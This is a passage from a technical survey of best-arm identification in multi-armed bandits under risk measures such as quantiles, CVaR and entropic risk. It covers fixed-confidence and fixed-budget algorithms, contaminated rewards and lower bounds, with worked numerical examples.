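where K is the number of arms and t is the number of pulls so far. It then names the arm with the best estimated quantile.

The algorithm returns a wrong arm with probability at most δ, and its average number of pulls divided by log(1/δ) approaches 1/V as δ tends to zero. No algorithm can do better in that limit. The only condition on the arms is that the best one is identifiable, which excludes problems where the gap is zero.

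The extra terms matter at ordinary error probabilities. With arms A and B, τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the stopping threshold is about 26, while log(1/δ) is about 3. If the samples match the true probabilities, the algorithm stops after about 825 pulls in total. The elimination algorithm of Nikolakakis and colleagues would stop after about 1,900 on the same samples. Even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the threshold is about 2.6 times log(1/δ).

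The algorithm also requires more computation than elimination does. The search for the hardest level x can have several local minima, so the current implementation checks candidate levels one by one.

### What makes the mean and CVaR learnable

The mean and CVaR can be learned if rewards are bounded and the learner knows the bound. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving probability ε to other rewards changes the mean by at most ε and CVaR at level τ by at most ε/τ, so a change too small to detect has a negligible effect on the ranking. Knowing only that some bound exists doesn't help, because a rare, very large reward could still lie just below it.

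A weaker assumption also works. Suppose the learner knows a number B such that the average of |reward|^p is at most B, for some p above 1. A reward of M with probability ε contributes εM^p to this average, so M can be at most (B/ε)^(1/p). The amount that this reward adds to the mean is then at most

εM ≤ B^(1/p) × ε^(1 − 1/p),

which shrinks to zero with ε. With p = 2 and B = 100, a reward with probability 10⁻⁶ can be at most 10,000 and can add at most 0.01 to the mean. To add 0.72, the gap between arms A and B, it would need a probability of at least 0.005, which a learner can detect with a modest number of pulls.

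The argument fails at p = 1, because the exponent of ε becomes zero and an arbitrarily rare reward can still add up to B to the mean. The condition p > 1 still allows heavy tails, including distributions with infinite variance. For CVaR, the bound on the shift is larger by a factor of 1/τ but still shrinks to zero. Agrawal and colleagues also give an asymptotically optimal algorithm for CVaR under this condition.

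The learner can't estimate B safely from the rewards, for the same reason that it can't estimate the mean. A jackpot of 10⁸ with probability 10⁻⁶ adds 10¹⁰ to the average squared reward but almost never appears in the data, so B has to come from elsewhere. In a computer simulation, the modeller knows the input distributions and can sometimes derive a bound on the output. For financial returns, historical research gives a fair idea of how fast the tails fall, but not of B itself. Agrawal and colleagues suggest estimating the average from data and multiplying it by a generous factor. They acknowledge that this is a pragmatic step that would need further assumptions to justify, and that a larger B increases the number of pulls.

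### Algorithms that do not know the bound

Without B, an algorithm can't guarantee a chosen error probability after a finite average number of pulls. But with a fixed budget of T pulls, its error probability can still tend to zero as T grows. *Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2019) gives such algorithms for the mean, CVaR, and weighted sums of the two.

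Their method limits the influence of extreme rewards. In estimating CVaR, it replaces any reward outside the range from −b to b by the nearer end of the range. In estimating the mean, it sets such rewards to zero. A narrow range makes the estimates stable but biased, so the algorithm widens the range as the number of pulls n grows. For the mean, b is n^q for a chosen q between 0 and 1, and for CVaR it can be n^(q/2). The error probability then falls at least as fast as a constant times

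exp(−γT^(1−q)), where γ > 0 depends on the arms.

An algorithm given p, B and the smallest gap between the arms can keep b fixed, and its error probability falls faster, as exp(−γ′T).

A small q gives a better rate in the long run, but the guarantee takes longer to begin because the range must become wide enough. With p = 2, B = 2 and a gap of 0.1 between means, the formula requires about 1,500 pulls per arm at q = 0.75 and about 3.3 billion at q = 0.25. If B is unknown, there is no way to tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

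The method did better in simulations than expected from these numbers. With ten arms, five of them heavy-tailed, its error rates for both the mean and CVaR were almost the same as those of algorithms that were given the bound and the gap. A harder test used a heavy-tailed arm with a mean loss of 1 and an exponential arm with a mean loss of 0.9. At q = 0.4 and 0.5, the narrow range cut off much of the heavy-tailed arm's loss and made that arm look better than it was, so the method made more errors than the algorithm that was given the bound and the gap. At q = 0.7 the difference disappeared.

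Kagrecha and colleagues later proved that some loss of speed is unavoidable. If an algorithm's error probability tends to zero on every problem in which some moment above the first is finite, that probability falls more slowly than exponentially whenever the better of two arms has a power-law tail of losses. An algorithm built around a particular B can have an exponential rate on problems that satisfy the bound, but on some problems that violate it, its error probability doesn't tend to zero even with unlimited data.

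Heavy tails matter with a fixed budget but not with fixed confidence, because the two settings use the KL divergence in opposite directions. With fixed confidence, the learner has to rule out a jackpot it has not seen. With a fixed budget, it errs when samples from the true arm look like samples from a rival. An arm that never pays the 10⁸ jackpot can't produce samples containing it, but an arm with a power-law tail occasionally produces extreme samples that make it look much better or worse than it is.

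Plain averages are safe, but they can be slow to identify the better arm. If that arm has Pareto losses, where the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−a), the error probability after T pulls can fall as slowly as 1/T^(a−1). At a = 2, reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many pulls. Not knowing the moment bound also hurts strategies designed for low regret. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) proves that improving their guarantee across all problems must worsen their guarantee on individual problems.

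### Contaminated rewards

In practice, extreme rewards may be errors rather than genuine values. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) studies a learner that, with probability ε, receives an arbitrary value instead of the true reward. Its example is a survey to find the academic department with the highest median salary, in which some people convert currencies wrongly or report yearly instead of monthly pay.

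If salaries range from zero to a million dollars, corrupting 10% of the answers can move the mean by about $100,000. The median moves much less. It moves most when all the false values are on one side of it. If they are all above, the observed median is the point where (1 − ε)F(x) = 1/2, which for ε = 0.1 is the 0.556-quantile of the true distribution. If they are all below, it is the 0.444-quantile. For normally distributed salaries with a standard deviation of $20,000, the median moves by at most about $2,800.

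More data can't remove the error from contamination, so the learner can find the arm with the best median only if the gap between the medians is large enough. Altschuler and colleagues define an effective gap, the difference between two medians minus the largest shift that contamination can cause in each. If the effective gap is zero or negative, no algorithm can reliably tell which arm is better. Otherwise, the number of pulls needed grows with the inverse square of the effective gap, and their lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. For two normal arms with standard deviation 1 and ε = 0.1, the medians must differ by more than 0.28. If they differ by 0.48, the effective gap is 0.2, and the learner needs about six times as many pulls as it would with clean data.

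An adversary who sees all the true rewards before choosing the false values does no more damage than one who chooses them in advance. The damage increases if the adversary can also choose which rewards to replace, at the same overall rate. With ε = 0.1, the observed median can then be anywhere between the true 0.4- and 0.6-quantiles, whose levels are almost twice as far from 0.5 as the limits without that choice. The algorithms need an upper bound on ε and a lower bound on how steeply the CDF rises near the median, but no assumption about the tails.

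Low quantiles are less robust than the median. By the same calculation, contamination can move the observed τ-quantile anywhere between the true quantiles at levels (τ − ε)/(1 − ε) and τ/(1 − ε). For a normal arm with ε = 0.05, this lowers the median by at most 0.07 standard deviations, but it can lower the 0.1-quantile by up to 0.34. If ε exceeds τ, false values can fill the bottom fraction τ of the sample and make the observed quantile arbitrarily low. This can happen to a cautious learner that maximises the 0.05-quantile if 6% of its data are wrong.

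### The price of learning from any distribution

A quantile can be learned without assumptions about the tails because it does not depend on how large extreme outcomes are. This insensitivity is also its main weakness as a way to control risk.

No functional avoids this trade-off entirely. Suppose an algorithm can rank a given pair of arms by some functional with a finite average number of pulls, while keeping its error probability low for every possible distribution. Then there must be some probability so small that no outcome with that probability can reverse the ranking, however bad the outcome is. Otherwise the learner would have to rule out ever rarer disasters, as it does for CVaR. For example, the mean of rewards clipped to a fixed range meets this condition, but it treats all rewards below the range alike.

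CVaR does respond to the size of a rare disaster, but a learner that uses it must assume a limit on the tails that doesn't come from the data. For example, assuming that the average squared reward is at most 100 rules out a one-in-a-million loss of 10⁸ before the first pull. If the assumption is wrong, maximising CVaR may not protect the learner from that loss either.

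## How well can it be done with a fixed number of samples?

A learner may have a fixed budget of T pulls, for example because a trial has enrolled a set number of patients. The learner does not have to certify its answer, but it cannot collect more data if two arms turn out to be close, so the result depends on how it divides the pulls among the arms.

### Accepting and rejecting arms in phases

Zhang and Ong (2021), in *Quantile Bandits for Best Arms Identification*, present an algorithm called Q-SAR, for quantile-based successive accepts and rejects. It looks for the m arms with the highest τ-quantiles among K arms, and m = 1 is the usual best-arm problem. Q-SAR takes its schedule from an algorithm for means by Bubeck and colleagues and replaces each sample mean with a sample quantile. It has K − 1 phases, and one arm leaves the contest in each. Phase p runs as follows:

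1. Pull every remaining arm until it has (T − K) / (s(K + 1 − p)) pulls in total, rounded up, where s = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.
2. Sort the remaining arms by estimated quantile. Let l be the number of arms still to be found.
3. Compute two gaps: the lead of the top arm over the arm in place l + 1, and the lead of the arm in place l over the bottom arm.
4. If the first gap is larger, accept the top arm. Otherwise reject the bottom arm.

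Q-SAR accepts the arm left after the last phase. With four arms and 1,000 pulls, each arm gets 158 pulls in the first phase, the three survivors get 52 more each, and the last two get another 105 each. Suppose the learner wants two arms and the first estimates are 9, 6, 5 and 4. The top arm leads the third by 4 and the second leads the bottom by 2, so Q-SAR accepts the top arm. It settles the clearest case first, because an estimation error is least likely to misclassify that arm, and close cases get the most pulls. When m = 1, the top arm's lead over the bottom arm is never smaller than its lead over the second, so the algorithm only rejects.

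### The hazard-rate assumption

The hazard rate of a reward distribution with density f is

h(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

The hazard rate at x measures how likely a reward is to be very close to x, given that it is at least x. Zhang and Ong explain it with mortality: a man of 88 is more likely to die within the next month than a man of 18. They assume that rewards are continuous and non-negative, and that the hazard rate never decreases as x rises and never falls below some L > 0. Exponential rewards meet these assumptions because their hazard rate is constant, but Pareto rewards do not, because their hazard rate falls as x grows.

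The assumption limits the distance between neighbouring rewards in a sorted sample. Q-SAR estimates the quantile by the k-th highest of n rewards, where k is n(1 − τ) rounded down. The average distance between the k-th and the next highest is at most 1/(kL), so an estimate that is a few places off in the list is only slightly off in value. From this, Zhang and Ong derive a separate bound for each direction. For any γ > 0, each of the following fails with probability at most e^(−γ):

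overestimate < 2√γ / (L√k) + 2γ / (Lk) + b/n

underestimate < 2√(γ(n − k + 1)) / (L(k − 1)) + b/n

The constant b depends on the density near the quantile. Both bounds shrink as 1/√n and are tighter at low quantile levels. For normal arms, a low quantile is harder to estimate than the median, but here the rewards are assumed to be nonnegative, with positive density down to zero. This assumption excludes the long tail of losses that matters most for a cautious learner.

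Assuming that the hazard rate never decreases also makes the guarantee depend on rewards near zero, even if the quantile is far away, because L then reflects the hazard rate at zero, where it is lowest and equals the density f(0). Adding 1 to every reward leaves comparisons between arms unchanged but makes L zero and the bounds useless until the 1 is subtracted again. Tan and colleagues mention a similar bound by Kolla and colleagues under milder assumptions, and add that any bound of this kind must involve the slope of the CDF near the quantile. Q-SAR runs without these constants, which appear only in its analysis.

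### The error bound

Zhang and Ong prove that Q-SAR returns a wrong set of arms with probability at most

2K² exp(−(T − K) / (sH)),

where H measures the difficulty of the problem. Its main term is

128(1 + τ) / ((1 − τ)²L²) × the largest value of j/Δ_(j)² over all j.

Here L is the smallest hazard rate of any arm, and Δ_(j) is the j-th smallest value gap. An arm's gap is the distance from its quantile to the m-th best quantile if the arm is outside the best m, and to the (m+1)-th best if it is among them.

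The earlier *Functional Bandits*, by Tran-Thanh and Yu, applies a general fixed-budget elimination scheme to several functionals, including quantiles. According to Zhang and Ong, its error bound for quantiles falls only as K²/T. The bound falls this slowly because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, under which an estimate misses by more than x with probability at most its variance divided by x². The variance shrinks as 1/n, so the bound does too. Cutting the bound from 5% to 0.05% therefore takes a hundred times the budget, whereas with an exponential bound it takes a fixed number of extra pulls, about 4.6sH. This comparison covers only what has been proved, and the older algorithm's actual errors may fall much faster than its bound.

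### What the simulations found

Zhang and Ong tested Q-SAR on three kinds of arm. The first two have rewards equal to the absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation 2, whose mean is 0 for the half-normal arms and 3.5 for the folded-normal arms. The third kind has exponential rewards with mean 4.

| Rewards | Mean | Median | 0.8-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 1.60 | 1.35 | 2.55 |
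| Folded normal | 3.60 | 3.50 | 5.21 |
| Exponential | 4.00 | 2.76 | 6.42 |

The first environment had 15 half-normal arms, 5 exponential arms and m folded-normal arms, and the task was to find the m arms with the best medians. The second had 15 half-normal arms, 5 folded-normal arms and m exponential arms, and the task was to find the m arms with the best 0.8-quantiles, which also have the best means. Each environment was run with m = 1 and m = 5, with 5,000 runs in each setting.

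Q-SAR had the lowest error rate throughout, though for m = 1 it tied with a version that only rejects, because the two algorithms are identical in that case. It beat uniform sampling and the elimination method of Tran-Thanh and Yu in the first environment, and the corresponding algorithms for means in the second.

The theory explains little of this performance. In the first environment with m = 1, the folded-normal arm has the smallest hazard rate, about 0.086, and H is at least 1.1 million. The bound therefore guarantees an error of at most 5% only after about 35 million pulls.

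A much simpler argument does better. Suppose the learner pulls every arm equally often and picks the highest estimated quantile. If the rewards are continuous, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of error by

K exp(−2TΔ²/K),

where Δ is the smallest level gap. In this environment the level gap is about 0.054, and 22,000 pulls are enough for the same guarantee. A normal approximation puts the real requirement for uniform sampling nearer 4,600. So exponential decay does not depend on the hazard rate, and most of the 35 million comes from measuring the problem by L and the value gap.

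The argument works for any tails, which sets quantiles apart from CVaR. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) uses the same kind of phased rejection with sample CVaRs and proves exponential decay for light-tailed arms. Kagrecha and colleagues proved that slower decay is unavoidable for CVaR without a known bound on the tails.

### Choosing whom to vaccinate

The third experiment concerned 100 doses of influenza vaccine, enough for 5% of a simulated population. Each of the 32 arms gave the doses to a different subset of five age groups. Zhang and Ong simulated 1,000 epidemics over 180 days for each arm. The reward was the proportion of people who had no symptomatic infection, and the objective was its median. The best strategy gave all doses to people aged 5 to 18, and the next two also included either the youngest children or adults up to 29.

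The budgets ran from 500 to 2,500 pulls for finding the best strategy and from 1,000 to 4,000 for finding the best three, again with 5,000 runs. At a budget of 500, Q-SAR makes its first rejection after five pulls of each arm. It did best among the quantile algorithms at finding the best three strategies. For finding the single best strategy, it was again the same as the version that only rejects.

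These data violated the hazard-rate assumption, so the error bound did not apply. In some simulations the virus never caused an epidemic, which left a cluster of rewards near 1. Zhang and Ong treat these runs as outliers that do not reflect the vaccine's efficacy, and they chose the median because such outliers hardly affect it. That is reasonable if the outbreak would have died out under any strategy. But if a strategy makes an outbreak more likely to die out, those runs are part of its benefit, and the median barely reflects them.

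### Does the median avoid risk?

Zhang and Ong present their work as a method for risk-averse decisions and begin with a toy example of two vaccines. The first has a mean and median efficacy of 3.50, and the second has a mean of 4.00 but a median of 2.80. The second is therefore better by mean, but the first is better by median. They consider the first less risky because the second gives many small rewards.

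The choice is cautious only because of how the second vaccine's rewards are skewed. The experiments' folded-normal and exponential arms have nearly the same means and medians as these two vaccines. The folded-normal arm has the higher quantile at every level up to about 0.66. At level 0.1, for example, its quantile is 1.06, compared with 0.42 for the exponential arm. Choosing by any low quantile would therefore select the same arm as choosing by the median.

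If the skew is reversed, so that the second arm's reward is 8 minus an exponential variable with mean 4, its mean is still 4, but its median is 5.23 and one reward in ten is below −1.2. Choosing by median would favor this arm over the folded-normal one, whose rewards are never negative. The vaccine study used the median for robustness, which is a better reason to use it than caution. A health authority worried about severe epidemics would need a lower quantile.

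### When a wider gap is no help

The second toy example is about efficiency. One arm has a mean of 1.45 and a 0.8-quantile of 2.33, and the other has a mean of 2.50 and a 0.8-quantile of 4.00. The second arm is better on both measures, but the gap is larger for the quantile (1.67) than for the mean (1.05), and Zhang and Ong conclude that using the quantile gives a smaller probability of error.

That would follow if the mean and the 0.8-quantile were equally easy to estimate. The published figures match exponential distributions, for which the standard error of the 0.8-quantile is twice that of the mean. The gap between arms is only 1.6 times as large at the 0.8-quantile as in the mean, so the quantile needs about 50% more pulls to distinguish the arms equally well. Choosing another level would not help, since 0.8 is almost exactly the best single quantile for comparing exponential arms.

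The table gives the number of pulls per arm at which the gap is three times the standard error of the estimated difference. The gaps are computed from the distributions and differ slightly from the published gaps.

| Arms compared | Objective | Gap | Standard error × √n | Pulls per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, means 1.45 and 2.50 | Mean | 1.05 | 2.89 | 68 |
| | 0.8-quantile | 1.69 | 5.78 | 105 |
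| Folded normal and exponential, mean 4 | Mean | 0.44 | 4.42 | 930 |
| | 0.8-quantile | 1.25 | 8.50 | 410 |

In the second simulated environment, the closest comparison is the lower half, where the gap almost triples while the standard error does not quite double. This explains why the quantile algorithms won. Zhang and Ong's bound is also weaker at high quantile levels. Moving from the median to the 0.8-quantile multiplies the factor (1 + τ)/(1 − τ)² by 7.5, so the gap has to grow at least 2.7 times before the bound improves.

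Changing the level can also change which arm is best. Zhang and Ong suggest that a practitioner may choose τ either to suit the application or to reduce the error probability, but these aims can conflict. With one arm of each kind from the experiments, the gap between the best two is 0.74 at the median and 1.21 at the 0.8-quantile. Someone who chose 0.8 for its wider gap would get the exponential arm, which is worse than the folded-normal arm at every level a cautious person would use. The error probability would be lower, but it would be the probability of missing the best arm at 0.8, not at the level that person cares about. Choosing τ for its gap is harmless only when the learner already knows that the arms rank the same at every level under consideration, and otherwise the choice has to be based on the application.

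### The best possible rate

With fixed confidence, the smallest possible number of pulls is known for each problem as the allowed error probability δ tends to zero, and one algorithm attains it on every problem. Qin (2023), in *Open Problem*, asked whether a similar result holds with a fixed budget of T pulls when arms are ranked by their means. If the error probability falls roughly as e^(−cT), such a result would give the largest possible exponent c for each problem and a single algorithm that always reaches it.

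The usual benchmark is an oracle that knows the arms' distributions, fixes in advance the share w_i of pulls that each arm i will get, and then picks the highest sample mean. Its exponent is

the maximum over w of the minimum over rivals of Σ w_i KL(rival arm i, true arm i),

where a rival is a problem with a different best arm. The fixed-confidence formula has the two distributions in the opposite order, which makes no difference for two normal arms with known variances. The best plan for those is to pull each arm in proportion to its standard deviation.

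Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proves that the answer to Qin's question is no for three or more arms from any regular one-parameter exponential family. Every algorithm whose error tends to zero on all such problems has, on some of them, an exponent at most about 85% of the oracle's with three arms, and about 56% with ten. The proof alters a baseline problem in several ways, each making a different arm the best. Distinguishing the altered problems from the baseline requires pulling different arms, so no single division of pulls suits them all.

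This also applies to quantiles when the learner knows, for example, that the arms are normal with the same known variance, because ranking them by mean and by quantile then gives the same order. It does not answer the question for quantiles of unrestricted distributions, where the oracle's rule of picking the highest sample mean can be wrong. Zhang and Ong left a matching lower bound for their problem to future work, and in 2025 Lau and Scarlett still cited Zhang and Ong's paper as the work on fixed-budget quantile identification.

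Estimating the oracle's shares from the data and following them can backfire, as Li and Wan (2026) show in *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*. For normal arms with unknown variances, any procedure whose error tends to zero and whose shares converge to the oracle's on every problem has an exponent of zero, so its error falls more slowly than exponentially. A few misleading early rewards can cause such a procedure to undersample an arm, leaving it too little data to correct the mistake. Reserving a fixed part of the budget for equal sampling restores exponential decay and, with three or more arms, can beat equal sampling alone. Li and Wan's results are for means, but the danger they describe is a reason to value Q-SAR's fixed schedule. With 21 arms, its first phase divides nearly a third of the budget equally among all of them.

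A logarithmic factor like the one in Q-SAR's bound also arises when arms are compared by their means. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, showed that on some problems every fixed-budget algorithm incurs a factor of log K that fixed-confidence algorithms avoid.

Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, prove that fixing the budget increases the number of samples needed at most logarithmically. Their method turns any suitable fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one. It divides the budget into equal stages and restarts the algorithm in each, first with a tiny allowed error probability and then with larger ones. With 3,200 samples and five stages of 640, the error probabilities could be 1/65,536, 1/256, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2.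 The method cuts off any run that uses up its stage's samples and returns the answer of the first run that stops by itself. If a run with a small allowed error probability stops by itself, its answer is very likely to be right, and with a large enough budget at least one run with a fairly small error probability will probably do so.

Balagopalan and colleagues state the result for means, but the proof never uses the mean. It needs only an algorithm that errs with probability at most δ and, with probability at least 1 − δ, stops within A log(1/δ) + C pulls, where A and C do not depend on δ. The quantile elimination algorithm of Nikolakakis and colleagues meets both conditions, with A proportional to the sum of 1/Δ_i² over the suboptimal arms, where Δ_i is the level gap. Converted in this way, it has an error probability that falls, once the budget is large enough, at least as fast as

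3 exp(−cT / (log T × the sum of 1/Δ_i²)) for some constant c > 0,

with no assumption about hazard rates or tails.

Whether the elimination algorithm improves on equal sampling depends on the gaps. Suppose one of 20 suboptimal arms has a level gap of 0.05 and the other 19 have gaps of 0.3. The sum in the elimination algorithm's bound is then 1/0.05² + 19/0.3² ≈ 611, whereas the bound for equal sampling depends on 21/0.05² = 8,400. The algorithm's log T factor and larger constants offset some of that advantage, and it also wastes data because each stage discards the samples from earlier stages. In a test that compared 32 normally distributed arms by their means, the algorithm made fewer errors than two standard fixed-budget algorithms at every budget except the smallest, 1,000 pulls.

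## Can the best arm be found for functionals beyond the mean and variance?

Tran-Thanh and Yu posed this question in general form in *Functional Bandits* (2014). The learner is given a functional but not the arms' reward distributions, and must find the arm that maximises the functional. The paper's motivating examples included entropy as well as risk measures. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, and some language-processing methods maximise it.

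Earlier algorithms relied on the fact that a sample mean is correct on average, however small the sample. Estimates of a quantile, a CVaR or an entropy can be systematically too high or too low in small samples. Tran-Thanh and Yu therefore assume only that the learner has an estimator with a known error bound. The probability that an estimate from n rewards is too high by x or more must be at most err(n, x), which falls as n or x grows. The same bound applies to the probability that the estimate is too low by x or more.

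Their algorithm, Batch Elimination, divides a fixed budget of T pulls into rounds, samples the remaining arms equally in each round, and then drops the arms with the lowest estimates. With eight arms and three rounds that each drop half of the arms, the learner needs 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 batches of T/14 pulls. The best arm survives unless some estimate is wrong by at least half the smallest gap d between the best arm's value and another's. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most

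14 × err(T/14 − 1, d/2).

So a learner that can estimate a functional can also find the arm where it is highest. This does not establish which functionals a learner can estimate well enough, or whether another method would need far fewer pulls.

### Which functionals a learner can rank

For rewards between 0 and 1, a single argument works for most functionals of interest. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the probability that a CDF estimated from n rewards differs from the true CDF by more than D at one or more points is at most 2e^(−2nD²). Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for a single fixed point, so the half-width D(n) from the quantile elimination algorithm, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n, can be reused for the whole CDF. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CDFs of all K arms stay within D(n) of their estimates at every n.

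The learner can then proceed as follows:

1. Pull every remaining arm once more, and draw a band of half-width D(n) around each estimated CDF.
2. For each arm, find the lowest and highest values that the functional takes on any CDF inside the band.
3. Drop every arm whose highest value is below another arm's lowest value.
4. Repeat until one arm remains, and name it.

As long as the bands contain the true CDFs, the rule never drops the best arm. It also stops if the functional is continuous, which here means that a small enough change in the height of the CDF changes the functional's value arbitrarily little. As n grows, the band narrows around the true CDF, so the lowest and highest values converge to the true value, and the ranges of any two arms with different values eventually stop overlapping. For every continuous functional with a unique best arm, the rule therefore finds that arm after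 a finite number of pulls, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Some of the unlucky runs may never end, as can happen with quantile elimination. A learner can avoid this by never dropping an arm and stopping once one arm's lowest value is above every other arm's highest value. The average number of pulls is then finite, because the chance that an estimated CDF is still wrong by a fixed amount falls exponentially with n.

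The number of pulls depends on how much the functional can change when the CDF changes. If changing the CDF by D changes the functional by at most L × D, the rule drops an arm once 4L × D(n) is below the arm's gap, so the number of pulls grows as L²/gap². L is 1 for the mean and 1/τ for CVaR at level τ, so CVaR at 0.1 can require a hundred times as many pulls as the mean for the same gap. Tan and colleagues give similar constants for spectral risk measures and shortfall risk. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of an arm's quantiles, with more weight on the bad ones. Shortfall risk is the largest amount one could subtract from every reward while keeping the average penalty for shortfalls within a set limit.

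Their survey also includes a continuous functional with no such constant. It comes from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of choice in which people overweight small probabilities. If the weight of a probability p is √p, an arm that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has the value √p. Raising p from 0.0001 to 0.0004 then raises the value from 0.01 to 0.02, which is 33 times the change in probability, and this ratio grows without bound as p approaches 0. The band rule still stops, but the number of pulls can grow as 1/gap⁴.

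The table shows when the rule stops at δ = 0.05 for the earlier arms A and B, if the sample frequencies match the true probabilities. A gives rewards of 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and B gives rewards of −10, 2 or 6 with probabilities 0.04, 0.16 and 0.8. We assume the learner knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 6 and rescales them to the range from 0 to 1.

| Objective | Better arm | Half-width at which the ranges separate | Pulls per arm |
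|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantile | A | 0.1 | 940 |
| Mean | B | 0.038 | 8,000 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | A | 0.023 | 23,400 |

For quantiles, the band rule is the same as the elimination algorithm described earlier. But quantiles are not continuous, so the rule may never stop, as with A and B at τ = 0.2. A jump in an arm's quantile doesn't matter if it can't change the ranking. For example, B is worse than an arm whose reward is always 7, whether B's 0.2-quantile is 2 or 6, so the rule soon drops B. The theory for quantiles therefore relies on the level gap instead of continuity.

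Bounded rewards are not enough to make the arm with the highest entropy identifiable. Suppose that, with a small probability ε, an arm's reward is replaced by one of M equally likely new values between 0 and 1. The arm's entropy rises by roughly ε × log M, which grows without bound as M increases, while the KL divergence from the original arm is only about ε. Any arm could therefore have the highest entropy because of values too rare to observe, just as an arm with unbounded rewards could have the highest mean because of a rare, very large reward. Identification becomes possible if the learner knows that rewards come from a fixed, finite set, because entropy is then continuous.

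Continuity of the functional is sufficient for finding the best arm, but not necessary. For example, the probability that a reward is rational is discontinuous, since it can be 0 for one arm and 1 for another with almost the same CDF. The band rule would fail here, but a learner that can recognise rational numbers could estimate the probability by counting rational rewards.

### The lower bound as a game

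The band rule shows that identification is possible, but it may use far more pulls than necessary. In *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) derived the lower bound that most later work uses. They ranked arms by their means, but their argument applies to any functional.

Consider an algorithm that errs with probability at most δ on every problem. On the true problem, it names the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. On a rival problem, where a different arm is best, it names that same arm with probability at most δ. The rewards must therefore provide enough evidence to distinguish the two problems. If N_i is the number of pulls of arm i, the requirement is

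the sum over arms of (average N_i) × KL(true arm i, rival arm i) ≥ (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ).

This has to hold for every rival at once. Dividing each arm's average number of pulls by the average total turns the counts into shares. The problem is then a game in which the learner chooses the shares and an opponent who sees them picks the rival that gives the least evidence per pull. The value of this game is V, introduced earlier, so the average number of pulls is at least (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ) / V.

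The functional affects only which problems count as rivals. For A and B at τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this version of the bound gives 85 pulls for the quantile, while the slightly weaker version used earlier gives 52. For CVaR at the same level, V is about 0.019 and the bound is about 140 pulls, while the band rule uses 46,800 pulls in total.

The optimal shares can give the second-best arm more pulls than the best one. For three arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and otherwise pay 0, Garivier and Kaufmann calculate optimal shares of about 39%, 42% and 19%. With the optimal shares, the learner gathers evidence against each inferior arm at the same rate. V usually has no simple formula, but for normal arms with known variance σ² and different means, 1/V lies between the sum of 2σ²/gap² over the arms and twice that sum, where the best arm's gap is its lead over the second-best.

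### Track-and-stop

Garivier and Kaufmann also gave an algorithm, track-and-stop, whose average number of pulls matches the bound as δ tends to 0. After each pull, it solves the game as if its current estimates were correct, then chooses the next arm to move towards the shares of pulls given by the solution. It stops when the evidence against the closest rival exceeds a threshold. The VaR algorithm described earlier works the same way.

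Like the fixed-budget procedures that follow estimated shares, track-and-stop needs a safeguard against misleading early rewards. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025), which extends the method to problems where several arms tie for best, describes one safeguard, a minimum share for every arm. The minimum shrinks over time so that the actual shares can still approach the optimal ones.

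Adapting the method to a new functional requires three things. The learner must be able to calculate KL_inf, the smallest divergence between an arm's distribution and one whose functional value is raised or lowered to a given level. The optimal sampling shares must converge as the estimates improve, and the stopping threshold must keep the error probability below δ.

Thresholds are often difficult to derive. *A General Framework for E-process Stopping Rules in Best-Arm Identification* (Park, Hwang and Park, 2026) replaces the usual evidence with e-processes. An e-process is a running score that is never negative and, if its hypothesis is true, has an average of at most 1 whenever the learner stops. The score of a true hypothesis therefore reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The learner keeps a score for each possible set of means and stops when every rival's score is above 1/δ, or (K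 − 1)/δ if it compares the arms in pairs. This removes the need for a special threshold but still requires a score that grows fast enough against every rival. Park and colleagues rank arms only by their means.

The match with the lower bound is also guaranteed only as δ approaches 0. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) therefore calls for an algorithm that also has a good guarantee at a fixed δ. Agrawal and colleagues recall that track-and-stop performs very well at δ = 0.1 when rewards are 0 or 1, but that the limiting formula was still inaccurate at δ = 10⁻²⁰ in a related problem about thresholds.

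### Expected utility and entropic risk

Expected utility is the easiest case beyond the mean. The learner converts each reward x into its utility u(x) and looks for the arm with the highest mean utility. If u is continuous and the rewards fill a known bounded range, this is the problem of finding the best mean among bounded rewards, for which an asymptotically optimal algorithm exists. If u is bounded, the rewards don't have to be, because a very large reward with probability ε can change the mean utility only in proportion to ε. The usual risk-averse utilities have no lower bound, however, so they still require a limit on losses.

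Entropic risk with a fixed aversion z > 0 values an arm at

−(1/z) × log(the mean of e^(−zX)).

This is highest when the mean of e^(−zX) is lowest, so the learner can replace every reward x by −e^(−zx) and again look for the highest mean. At z = 0.05, arm A has a value of 3.99 and arm B 4.38. At z = 0.1, A has a value of 3.98 and B only 3.87, because the rare reward of −10 has more weight.

Even after the reduction to a mean, finding the best arm under entropic risk can take many pulls. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10, one arm always gives 10, and another always gives 9.5. To rank the arms by their means, a learner has to rule out that the first arm gives 0 with probability 0.05, which would cancel its lead. At δ = 0.05, this takes at least 52 pulls of the first arm on average. Under entropic risk with z = 1, a probability of about 1 in 34,000 would cancel the lead, and ruling it out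 takes about 90,000 pulls. In general, the number of pulls needed can grow exponentially with z times the range of the rewards.

### Entropic risk over several steps

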